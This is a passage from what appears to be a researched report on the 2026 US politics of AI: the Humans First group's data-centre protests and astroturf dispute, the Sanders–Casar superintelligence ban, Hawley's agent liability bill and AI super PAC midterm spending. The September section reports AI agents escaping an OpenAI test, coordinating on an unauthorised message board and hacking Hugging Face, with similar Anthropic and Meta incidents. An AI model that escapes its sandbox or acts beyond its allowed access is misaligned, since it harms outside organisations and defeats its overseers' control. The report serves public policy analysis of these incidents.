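In June, Humans First turned to data centres. Kremer called a national day of protest against them for July 18 and compared the anger to the early Tea Party. The group had 13 locations in five states when it told Axios about the plan (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026). By the eve of the protests it had at least 125, according to the Reuters report *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026). The Straits Times' version of the report, *US data centre protests go national as backlash grows* (2026), gives Texas the most events, with 16, followed by Georgia with 11.

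The group later claimed 142 protests in 42 states. Fox News Digital repeated the figure in a summary reposted by Instapundit's *ASTROTURF ALL THE WAY DOWN* (2026), but disputed the impression it gave. Townhall (2026) quotes the Fox review at length and reports that footage from five events in California, Georgia, Missouri and South Carolina showed sparse crowds.

These accounts can both be accurate. Five events are less than 4 per cent of 142, and a reporter looking for small crowds can easily find five. But the number of events does not measure attendance, and nobody has published a national total. Transformer's reporter counted more than 30 people at a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. At 30 people per event, the total would have been about 4,300. That estimate rests on a single protest in terrible weather, but it suggests that national turnout could have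 been modest despite the large number of events.

Fox's *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) also reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists to run the protests. A chapter of the Illinois Green Party organised one event near Chicago, and a group founded to resist Trump's agenda was an organiser in Georgia. The Dossier's *Astroturf Exposed* (2026), published the day before the protests, reported that an organiser in California had posted on Facebook celebrating the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

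Humans First told Axios in June that it welcomed all comers, although its main aim was to rally conservatives, and Kremer told Reuters that the anger over data centres was non-partisan. It invited local groups to sign themselves up, which explains how the number of locations grew from 13 to more than 125 in a month, and probably why it did not know every organiser's history. In Kenilworth, progressives wrote to a local organiser, Renee Spaziani, because they feared that Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. On the day, journalists told her about Kremer's part in January 6, and she kept her attention on the data centre.

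The local organisers had their own reasons to protest, and most Americans shared their unease. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that June, only 14 per cent of respondents said they would support a data centre for AI projects in their own community. The Dossier conceded that the protests drew on "genuine, widespread public concern", though it blamed domestic and foreign groups for stirring up that concern.

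The change of subject could help safety advocates, because blocking data centres might slow the training of dangerous models. But the dangers listed on the protest website were secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Few of those objections would apply to a quiet, clean data centre with published contracts, even if a company trained an uncontrollable model there. Kremer did mention "dangerous AI systems" in her announcement, but she and some organisers told Reuters that they opposed moratoriums on data-centre approvals such as New York's. The Kenilworth protesters, by contrast, wanted to stop construction at once.

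### The "America First AI Policy" platform

Humans First published a platform called "America First AI Policy" in mid-October. It combined stronger guardrails for AI with export controls and limits on visas, according to Semafor's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

Most safety advocates would support stronger guardrails, and many have long asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. But the two groups may want these controls for different reasons. A safety advocate may want them to give Washington time to slow down safely, or something to trade in negotiations with Beijing. A nationalist may want them so that America wins, and would use the time gained to build faster. The platform's title suggests the nationalist purpose, while Miller and the Future of Life Institute wanted an understanding with China about superintelligence.

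Safety advocates are least likely to share the plank on visa restrictions. Research on controlling AI depends on a small number of specialists, many of them born abroad. Max Tegmark grew up in Sweden, and Stuart Russell was born in England. If foreign researchers could not work in the United States, some would join laboratories abroad, including ones not subject to American rules.

The demand fits Bannon's fight against H-1B visas much better than it fits AI safety. Fewer engineers might slow the companies down, and screening could make it harder for foreign governments to steal a model's weights. But a safety advocate who cared about theft would want better security at the laboratories and background checks for everyone, whatever their nationality. One who wanted to slow the race would prefer a rule that applied to the companies' models. Bannon's opponents in the visa fight were the tech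 right, who are closer than the populists to most safety advocates on immigration.

### The accusation and the accusers

The accusation that Humans First was astroturf, a campaign organised or funded by a few people but presented as a spontaneous popular movement, began with the essay Sacks shared during the New York meeting. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built the group to win conservatives over to regulation they would reject if a progressive proposed it. He cited the two incorporators' jobs at the Center for AI Safety and the more than $12 million the Center had received from Coefficient Giving. Sacks's widely viewed phrase "a censorship power play" came from Schachtel. When the group split in April, Schachtel called the split a confession, arguing that a real movement could not change its politics in a weekend.

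Others added to the charge over the summer. Several of them had interests of their own.

| Accuser | What they alleged | Known position or backing |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schachtel, The Dossier | Effective altruists built the group and still direct its message | Policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, which supports Trump's AI plan |
| David Sacks | The group is a bid for censorship | Venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser in March; later moved to an "advisory" position, according to Transformer |
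| Bull Moose Project | Effective altruists spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired Republicans as cover | "America First" advocacy group; the Washington Examiner names no donors |
| Parker Thayer, Capital Research Center | The group used a progressive organising platform | Researcher at a right-wing watchdog |
| Fox News Digital | Left-wing activists ran protests under a conservative label | News outlet; no AI industry funding reported |

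Nathan Leamer made a different complaint. He helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. He compared Kremer to the soldier who led the storming of the Bastille and said nobody was better at "storming buildings". The descriptions of the group as a disguise for Californian progressives and as a dangerous MAGA mob are hard to reconcile, though the first could fit its founders and the second its later leaders.

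Schachtel had an interest in the dispute, but his central claim was correct. Transformer confirmed that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated the group, and Fox News Digital found Center staff in the incorporation records. Schachtel also reported that the same people set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. Transformer and Fox do not mention this organisation, but advocacy groups often have one, and its existence would not be evidence of deceit.

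Other claims are weaker. Schachtel said the group had changed direction without "any internal backlash", but Allen left over the change. The $5.9 billion figure covers six years of a whole movement's spending on many left-of-centre causes, and does not show how much reached Humans First. It is about eleven times Justen's count of Open Philanthropy's giving to AI risk. Logan Dobson, of the consultancy Targeted Victory, appears to have been wrong to claim that the group had posted AI-generated pictures of protesters.

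Thayer identified the platform as Action Network, which describes its purpose as building progressive power. In *Fake MAGA?*, a June article in the Daily Wire, Berrien treats the group's use of the platform as proof of hidden left-wing politics, but the group may simply have kept the software from the months when it had a progressive wing. Berrien also reverses the order of events by describing the "nonpartisan" label, which came from the NBC report in March, as a retreat from the "America First" position that the group adopted in April.

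The censorship charge is the weakest. The May letter asked the government to test for dangers such as bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, which do not depend on a chatbot's politics. Schachtel warned that the people who designed Humans First would control the rules, but if Trump had granted the letter's request, his own officials would have run the tests. Conservatives have some reason to worry that a later administration could stretch "harm" to cover speech. The remedy is a narrow legal definition of what the tests may look for.

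### Where the money came from

In the documented chain of funding, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the Center for AI Safety, which lent money to Humans First. In 2023 VentureBeat reported that the Center received more than 90 per cent of its funding through Open Philanthropy. Transformer puts the grants from November 2022 to early 2024 at more than $10.5 million. The Dossier's total of more than $12 million may include later grants or count the same period differently.

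Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years, and said of Humans First: "We have not taken any money from him." The first statement may be true if "several years" is read loosely, since the grants ran until at least 2023. The second seems true of direct gifts, because no critic has identified a grant from Moskovitz or his foundation to Humans First, but it leaves out the loan from the Center. Some of the Center's money in January 2026 may have come from other donors, so nobody can show that Moskovitz's money paid for the launch, but without his earlier support the Center might not have been able to make the loan.

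In the summer Kremer confirmed to Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan. She would not say how large it was, but she planned to raise money faster to repay it. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders. The loan would be ordinary if it had a normal interest rate and a fixed repayment date, but it would amount to a gift if the lender never expected to recover the money. The group could resolve much of the dispute over its funding by publishing the loan's amount and terms and a list of its large donors. It would struggle to justify refusing, since it has asked politicians to refuse Big AI's money.

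### Who decided what the group did

Funding alone does not establish whether safety advocates controlled Humans First, but the evidence that they did is strong for its first months. Staff of the Center for AI Safety founded the group, and members of the Center asked Steinhauser and others to suggest leaders for its conservative half. He recommended Kremer at the start of the year. She told the Washington Examiner that the group had already separated from the Center when she joined. That may be legally correct, but members of the Center were still helping to choose the group's leaders. Steinhauser also runs a safety group, whose political arm receives donations from people with ties to effective altruism, according to the New York Times report.

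The Center denied that effective altruists had used it to plant the group, and wrote on X that "the less influence" effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. The statement was surprising because Open Philanthropy had largely funded the Center, though it might have been sincere. Jason Hausenloy, who leads the Center's policy work, said in a personal capacity that the group's focus on ordinary Americans suited the Center too.

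Schachtel wrote that the staff were now delivering a message "drafted by those leftist donors", but he published no draft, instruction or contract. The May letter resembles what safety donors want, as one would expect if they controlled the group or if Bannon and Kremer simply agreed with them. Hawley had already proposed licences for AI companies more than two years before Humans First existed.

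The positions that safety donors would not have chosen are better evidence of who controlled Humans First. In its March pledge, the group told politicians to refuse money from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. A safety donor would also have had little reason to fund complaints about water and noise, or to ask for visa restrictions. A donor might have accepted these positions to hide their influence, but that theory would fit any evidence. By October, Humans First was behaving like Kremer's organisation.

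The astroturfing charge fits the group's launch much better than it fits the July protests. A few professionals at a safety organisation created and financed a movement that described itself as grassroots, and according to The Dossier, its website did not name them, though its organisers disclosed the Center's role when reporters asked. Many of the July protesters already opposed a particular building near their homes, and in Kenilworth most of those Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

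## September 2026: shared alarm and different remedies

In the same month as the Humans First protests, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. An agent is a model that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with software tools, often unsupervised for hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A follow-up investigation by METR, a non-profit that studies frontier models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

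Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations from test environments that had mistakenly been connected to the internet, and Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Reuters quoted his explanation that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030.

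On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI systems. His main reasons were that AI was increasingly able to improve itself and that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face had gone undetected. He also asked for transparency laws and outside audits. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him within a day, and AI shares fell worldwide the following Monday.

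### Trump's answer

Trump replied on Monday, September 14, in a series of posts. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Reuters took his remark that existing law was enough as an indication that he would not sign a new one.

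Trump and the populists both distrusted the executives. Trump treated their warnings as a trick, while Bannon said the "oligarchs" were finally admitting that they had lied about the dangers. Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces* (2026) reported that Sacks was urging the president to keep his position and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was arguing against it.

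A week later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He said he had directed officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded from his remarks that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning. Intended or not, the change created a problem for people who had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, because voters who adopted the president's usage could think the signers wanted to prohibit all AI.

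### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute had arranged a day-long conference in Washington for September 15, and the week's events made it newsworthy. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) listed speakers from every part of the coalition that had signed the institute's declaration in March, including Coxon, Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, Megan Garcia, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. The politicians included Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had stopped the moratorium; Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had lost a congressional primary centred on AI safety.

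The two best-known speakers were Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". He also called the president's ignorance of the subject embarrassing. Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders's summary of the risk. He acknowledged that they had "quite different" opinions of Trump, but said they were trying to rise above partisanship.

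They had not become partners, though. According to Il Foglio, which wrongly describes the two men as the organisers, Sanders's spokesperson said they were not coordinating and did not wish to appear together. They spoke one after the other at someone else's event, much as signatories of the institute's texts had signed the same document without having to meet.

Their remedies differed first in who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to legislate, while Bannon wanted Trump to use executive power. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Bannon as saying that legislation on so complicated a subject would "take a while". He was right that Congress would be slow to act, as the House was about to begin its election recess. Even Speaker Mike Johnson, who thought guardrails "potentially" necessary, ruled out a moratorium on development. Executive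 action had a recent precedent, since officials had used export controls to hold back two of Anthropic's models that summer. But a president can revoke an executive order, as happened with Biden's order on AI, and Trump had called the danger a hoax the day before. He could also veto any bill Sanders got through Congress.

They also disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty to pause the development of advanced AI with President Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington the following week. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, the safety group closest to the populists, sided with Sanders. On September 2, the group's Brendan Steinhauser had called for an "enforceable,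 verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Individuals who broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve.

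According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act. Until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly a president filled the department's posts, and a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by doing nothing.

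The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say the best models of 2026 already did. The September 23 press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds people across most domains or is able to destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Casar said the ban would also cover "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions.

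No Republican is known to have joined the bill. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed it, but no Republican politician or populist. Bannon had endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025 and again in March, so in principle this was the law he had asked for. But the October statement would have let the prohibition end when scientists and the public were satisfied, while the bill makes it permanent. The bill would also create a new federal department, which few conservatives want. Casar and Sanders presented it as a priority for Democrats if they won Congress in November, which gave Republicans a reason to stay away whatever they thought of superintelligence.

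Some safety advocates did not endorse the bill either. Steinhauser said the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that his group wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His group works mainly with conservatives, none of whom would support the bill, so it had little to gain from an endorsement.

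### The White House accord

Trump offered an alternative on September 29, when AI executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The document is called an accord on superintelligence, a term the president had recently adopted. It makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and sets out layers of controls and audits for companies to adopt. Trump described it as "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal said the next day that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

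Neither Bannon nor Kremer appears to have responded publicly to the accord, which fell far short of the mandatory testing and government approval that their letter had requested in May and did little to satisfy Bannon's call for executive action two weeks earlier. Their silence fits the populists' habit of blaming Trump's advisers rather than Trump, who had put his own name to this policy. But it is weak evidence, since they may have been busy in the last weeks of an election campaign.

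Hawley came closest to responding to the accord, although he is not reported to have mentioned it by name. He published his own plan in The Washington Post on the day of the signing and held a hearing the next day.

### Hawley's hearing

Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On September 30 it met to discuss "rogue AI". Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

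Hawley declined to say whether AI threatened human existence because he did not know. He objected to executives who described their products as out of control and then avoided paying for the harm. MeriTalk quotes his complaint about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". He thought that in return for their warnings the companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law, permission to collaborate with one another and a role in writing the rules, and he answered "no, no, no" to all three.

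Hawley had shifted his emphasis more than his views. A year earlier he had sponsored a bill that defined loss of control in detail, and two weeks before the hearing he was still asking for a vote on it. He could want the government to test for loss of control without believing that it would end the world. At the hearing, though, Blumenthal was the one who spoke up for the testing bill that he and Hawley had written.

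Most of the other Republicans focused on China. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must not fall behind. Ashley Moody of Florida was more receptive and asked the witnesses about reporting incidents.

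### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The next day, October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told the subcommittee about a gap in hacking laws. They often require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals, and when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, there may be no person who intended it.

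Under the bill, operators, meaning those who run agents, would face civil and criminal liability if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to block operators and developers from committing hacking offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy said that heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

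In his newspaper article, Hawley had promised to punish companies that designed agents "in a reckless fashion". The bill's test for developers looks stricter, because it covers companies that had "reason to know" of a serious risk, even if they did not notice it, as well as those that knowingly ignored one. But the bill does not impose the strict liability that Ohm recommended.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) gave the conservative case against the plan. It argued that the people who commit a hack should be liable for it, and that suing the developer is like making a car manufacturer pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars. It also said heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China.

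The comparison works well when a criminal is using the AI. One witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos, described an AI model that had guided attackers into the control network of a water facility. The attackers are plainly to blame in that case, though one might still ask why the model helped them. The comparison works badly for the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was trying to rob anything and the attack was more like a car leaving the factory's test track by itself and driving into the bank.

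A more practical difficulty is who ends up paying. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers had rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract can't transfer a prison sentence, but a large developer might use one to make a dentist's office that bought an agent to manage appointments pay for civil claims.

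### Slowing down together

Many safety advocates think the main danger comes from the race between AI companies, so making each company pay for accidents does not remove it. For example, three companies about to train much more capable models might each be willing to wait a year if the others did. None would wait alone, because it would lose customers and staff to the other two, but they could solve this by agreeing to wait.

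Such an agreement, however, is a promise among competitors to hold back better products, and a customer or prosecutor could challenge it under antitrust law. The companies were therefore interested in an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence legislation. By October 7, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The administration meant that the companies were trying to keep rivals out.

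On this point Hawley agreed with the administration he was defying on regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to train could also discuss whom to exclude and what to charge, and an exemption would make it harder for anyone to stop them. A populist who objects that five companies have too much power would see letting them plan together as one of the worst remedies available, while a safety advocate who expects a catastrophe within a few years would see higher prices as a minor concern.

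The disagreement is narrower than it looks. If the government ordered the slowdown, the companies would need no exemption, because competitors who obey the same law are not conspiring. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested something close to this when he testified before Hawley's own subcommittee. He put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 50 per cent and asked the government to step in and move computing power away from that work, according to a Taiwanese report of the hearing (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Hawley's three refusals do not rule out such intervention, though his bill does not include it.

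The partners agreed that the industry should not write its own rules. The September 16 letter to Senate leaders, which ARI published, asked that the government and "not AI companies" set the standards, because the companies had broken the public's trust. The letter differed from Hawley on the size of the danger, describing the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The Institute for Family Studies, which had come to the issue through concerns about children and work, signed the letter. Humans First did not.

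### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the most powerful sponsors of any of the bills, were still negotiating theirs, partly by revising one that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. It centred on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the commerce secretary could demand proof without waiting for an accident. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

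Hawley's bill also depends on what counts as reasonable, since it punishes developers who lack reasonable safeguards. An official enforcing the duty of care could judge this while the model was still in the laboratory, whereas a prosecutor using Hawley's bill would normally judge it after an agent had broken into something, when it would be easier to tell which safeguards had been missing.

Safety advocates had reason to like much of this draft, particularly the power to block unsafe models, but its preemption of state law was an obstacle. One Senate aide cited someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons as an example of the risks that states could no longer regulate, according to a September 11 Reuters report carried by CNA, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, said he aimed to deal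 with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Hawley and the groups behind the September 16 letter were still united in opposing preemption, though they agreed on little else in the draft.

### What each remedy would have done in July

The attack on Hugging Face is useful for comparing these proposals because it happened during a test and involved unreleased OpenAI models.

If the AI Agent Accountability Act had been law in July, OpenAI could have faced liability as both developer and operator. Prosecutors would have had to show that it knew, or should have known, that its agents could hack. OpenAI had said that its usual safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" for the evaluation, which suggests that it understood what they were for. The company could have answered that safeguards must be off to measure what a model can do, and that it had relied on the isolated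 environment instead. A jury would have had to decide whether that isolation was a reasonable safeguard, given that 1,200 agents had been passing messages on a board nobody was watching. If OpenAI had lost, Hugging Face could have recovered its costs and an executive might have gone to prison.

These remedies would not have stopped the attack unless fear of the law had made OpenAI more careful beforehand. They also depend on someone identifying the culprit. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI admitted they were its own. In May, attackers had flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later connected that attack to OpenAI agents, and the company said it was investigating. Senator Ruben Gallego complained at the hearing that the industry was not required to report rogue models.

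A rule requiring testing before release would not have stopped the attack either, because the models were unreleased and already being tested. Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act would bar only deployment outside the company. The September 16 letter goes further by asking for examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally", and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, asked the subcommittee for evaluators embedded in companies during development. Such an evaluator might have noticed the message board. But the test environment itself leaked in July, so a testing law would also need standards for the laboratories where tests take place.

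Testing would have kept the same models from customers if an independent evaluator had found that they could escape from a sealed environment and break into another company, and if the government could refuse a release until OpenAI had fixed the problem. Liability would have let OpenAI decide whether to release them. In Hawley's own example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency department, the liability law would compensate surviving patients after the crash, while the testing law would protect patients from it.

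The duty of care addressed catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the attack. A break-in at a software company is not a catastrophe, although a regulator could have treated it as a warning of one. The Sanders–Casar bill would have forbidden further training of models above its threshold. It might also have forbidden OpenAI from testing the ones it already had, depending on what counts as deploying them.

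Liability works best when companies know how to be safe but save money by not bothering. Some of July's failures look like that, since a company can watch a message board if it chooses to. But Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the subcommittee that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The threat of prison may persuade an executive to buy better monitoring, but it can't help if nobody has invented monitoring that works, which safety advocates fear will be true of superintelligence.

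## November 2026: the midterm elections and the partners' position in the next Congress

None of the remedies that Congress debated in September had become law by the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. Democrats won both houses, taking Republican seats in states as conservative as Texas and South Carolina. During the year, two networks of super PACs, one for stricter AI rules and one against, had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence who would write those rules.

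### The money on each side

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the safety network, Public First, in late 2025. They meant it to support candidates of either party who wanted to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Most of its money goes first to Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, and then to super PACs, which must name theirs. Jobs and Democracy PAC spends for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

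Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that the company distinguishes these gifts from election spending. This distinction is unlikely to satisfy a suspicious populist, because a gift that pays for general campaigning can free another donor's money for elections. In June, Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the group declines to name its donors, although its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue.

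The super PAC network's Republican arm had raised $8.41 million by September 30, all but about $170,000 of it from other parts of the network, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. By December 1 it had reported spending $7.88 million on candidates. The Democratic arm had reported spending $18.49 million by then, including $15.03 million on Alex Bores, who lost his New York primary in June (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). Excluding the spending on Bores, the Republican arm spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one.

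Leading the Future, the opposing network, wants a single, light federal framework to replace state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Its lead committee had raised $75.98 million by October 14 and had $23.82 million left, according to Libnanews. The committee passes most of its money to sister super PACs. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.3 million of spending by those committees across 50 races, half supporting Republicans and 22 per cent opposing Bores.

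Both networks spent more than these totals. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives Public First's own figure of more than $63 million and puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. Some of the additional money went through other groups. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which spent the same amount helping the Democrat Manny Rutinel win a Colorado primary. Voters did not know where the money came from until Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed it the day after the primary. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

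The totals above leave out donations from the last weeks of the campaign, which the committees had to report to the Federal Election Commission on December 3. Neither AI network spent on the scale of Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., which reported that day that it had spent $471 million in 2026, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*.

Few of the advertisements dealt with AI. Leading the Future promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA" (Koltai, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026). Similarly, on the safety side, an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah congresswoman whom Defending Our Values supported, quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down" (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).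 Voters who chose Maloy because of that advertisement were not expressing a view on frontier models.

### Eight Republicans and a Democratic wave

Defending Our Values supported eight Republicans. The fullest account of their results is Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), from the progressive Higher Ground Institute. Gage concludes that the network's Democrats won and its Republicans "mostly lost", and she names five of the Republicans.

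| Candidate | Race | Safety money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas 35th District | $1.49 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer | Texas 9th District | $905,000 | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Florida 25th District | $857,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 | Won |

She leaves out Maloy ($999,000), Kevin Hern ($808,000), who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma, and John Cowan ($759,000). If all three won, the Republican record would be four wins and four losses. She also leaves Bores out of her verdict on the Democrats, though the Democratic arm spent four-fifths of its money on him. Overall, ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won seats, according to NDTV Profit.

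All five candidates in the table had won their nominations, and at least part of the money was meant to help them do so. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* dates about $480,000 of the spending on De La Cruz and $224,000 of that on Mealer to the last two weeks of February, just before the Texas primary. The payment for Ricketts came on February 10. The network also spent $740,000 against Daniel Franzese, Singer's rival for the nomination. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both AI networks mostly did not support candidates directly in the general election.

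Campaign money is better spent in a primary than in a general election, because fewer people vote and party loyalty does not decide the result. Al Olszewski lost a Montana Republican primary by 30 points after an industry-backed super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. But spending can also fail in a primary. Bores lost his even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him.

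The four who lost in November were all running for Democratic-held seats, whereas Ricketts was defending his own. Singer's opponent was a sitting congressman, Jared Moskowitz. The two Texas seats look easier, because the state's Republicans redrew them in 2025 to favour their party. On the new lines Trump would have won the 35th by about 10 points in 2024 and the 9th by about 20. But a lead of that size was not safe in 2026. Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). De La Cruz therefore did no worse than expected for a Republican in his district that year, and Mealer perhaps only slightly worse.

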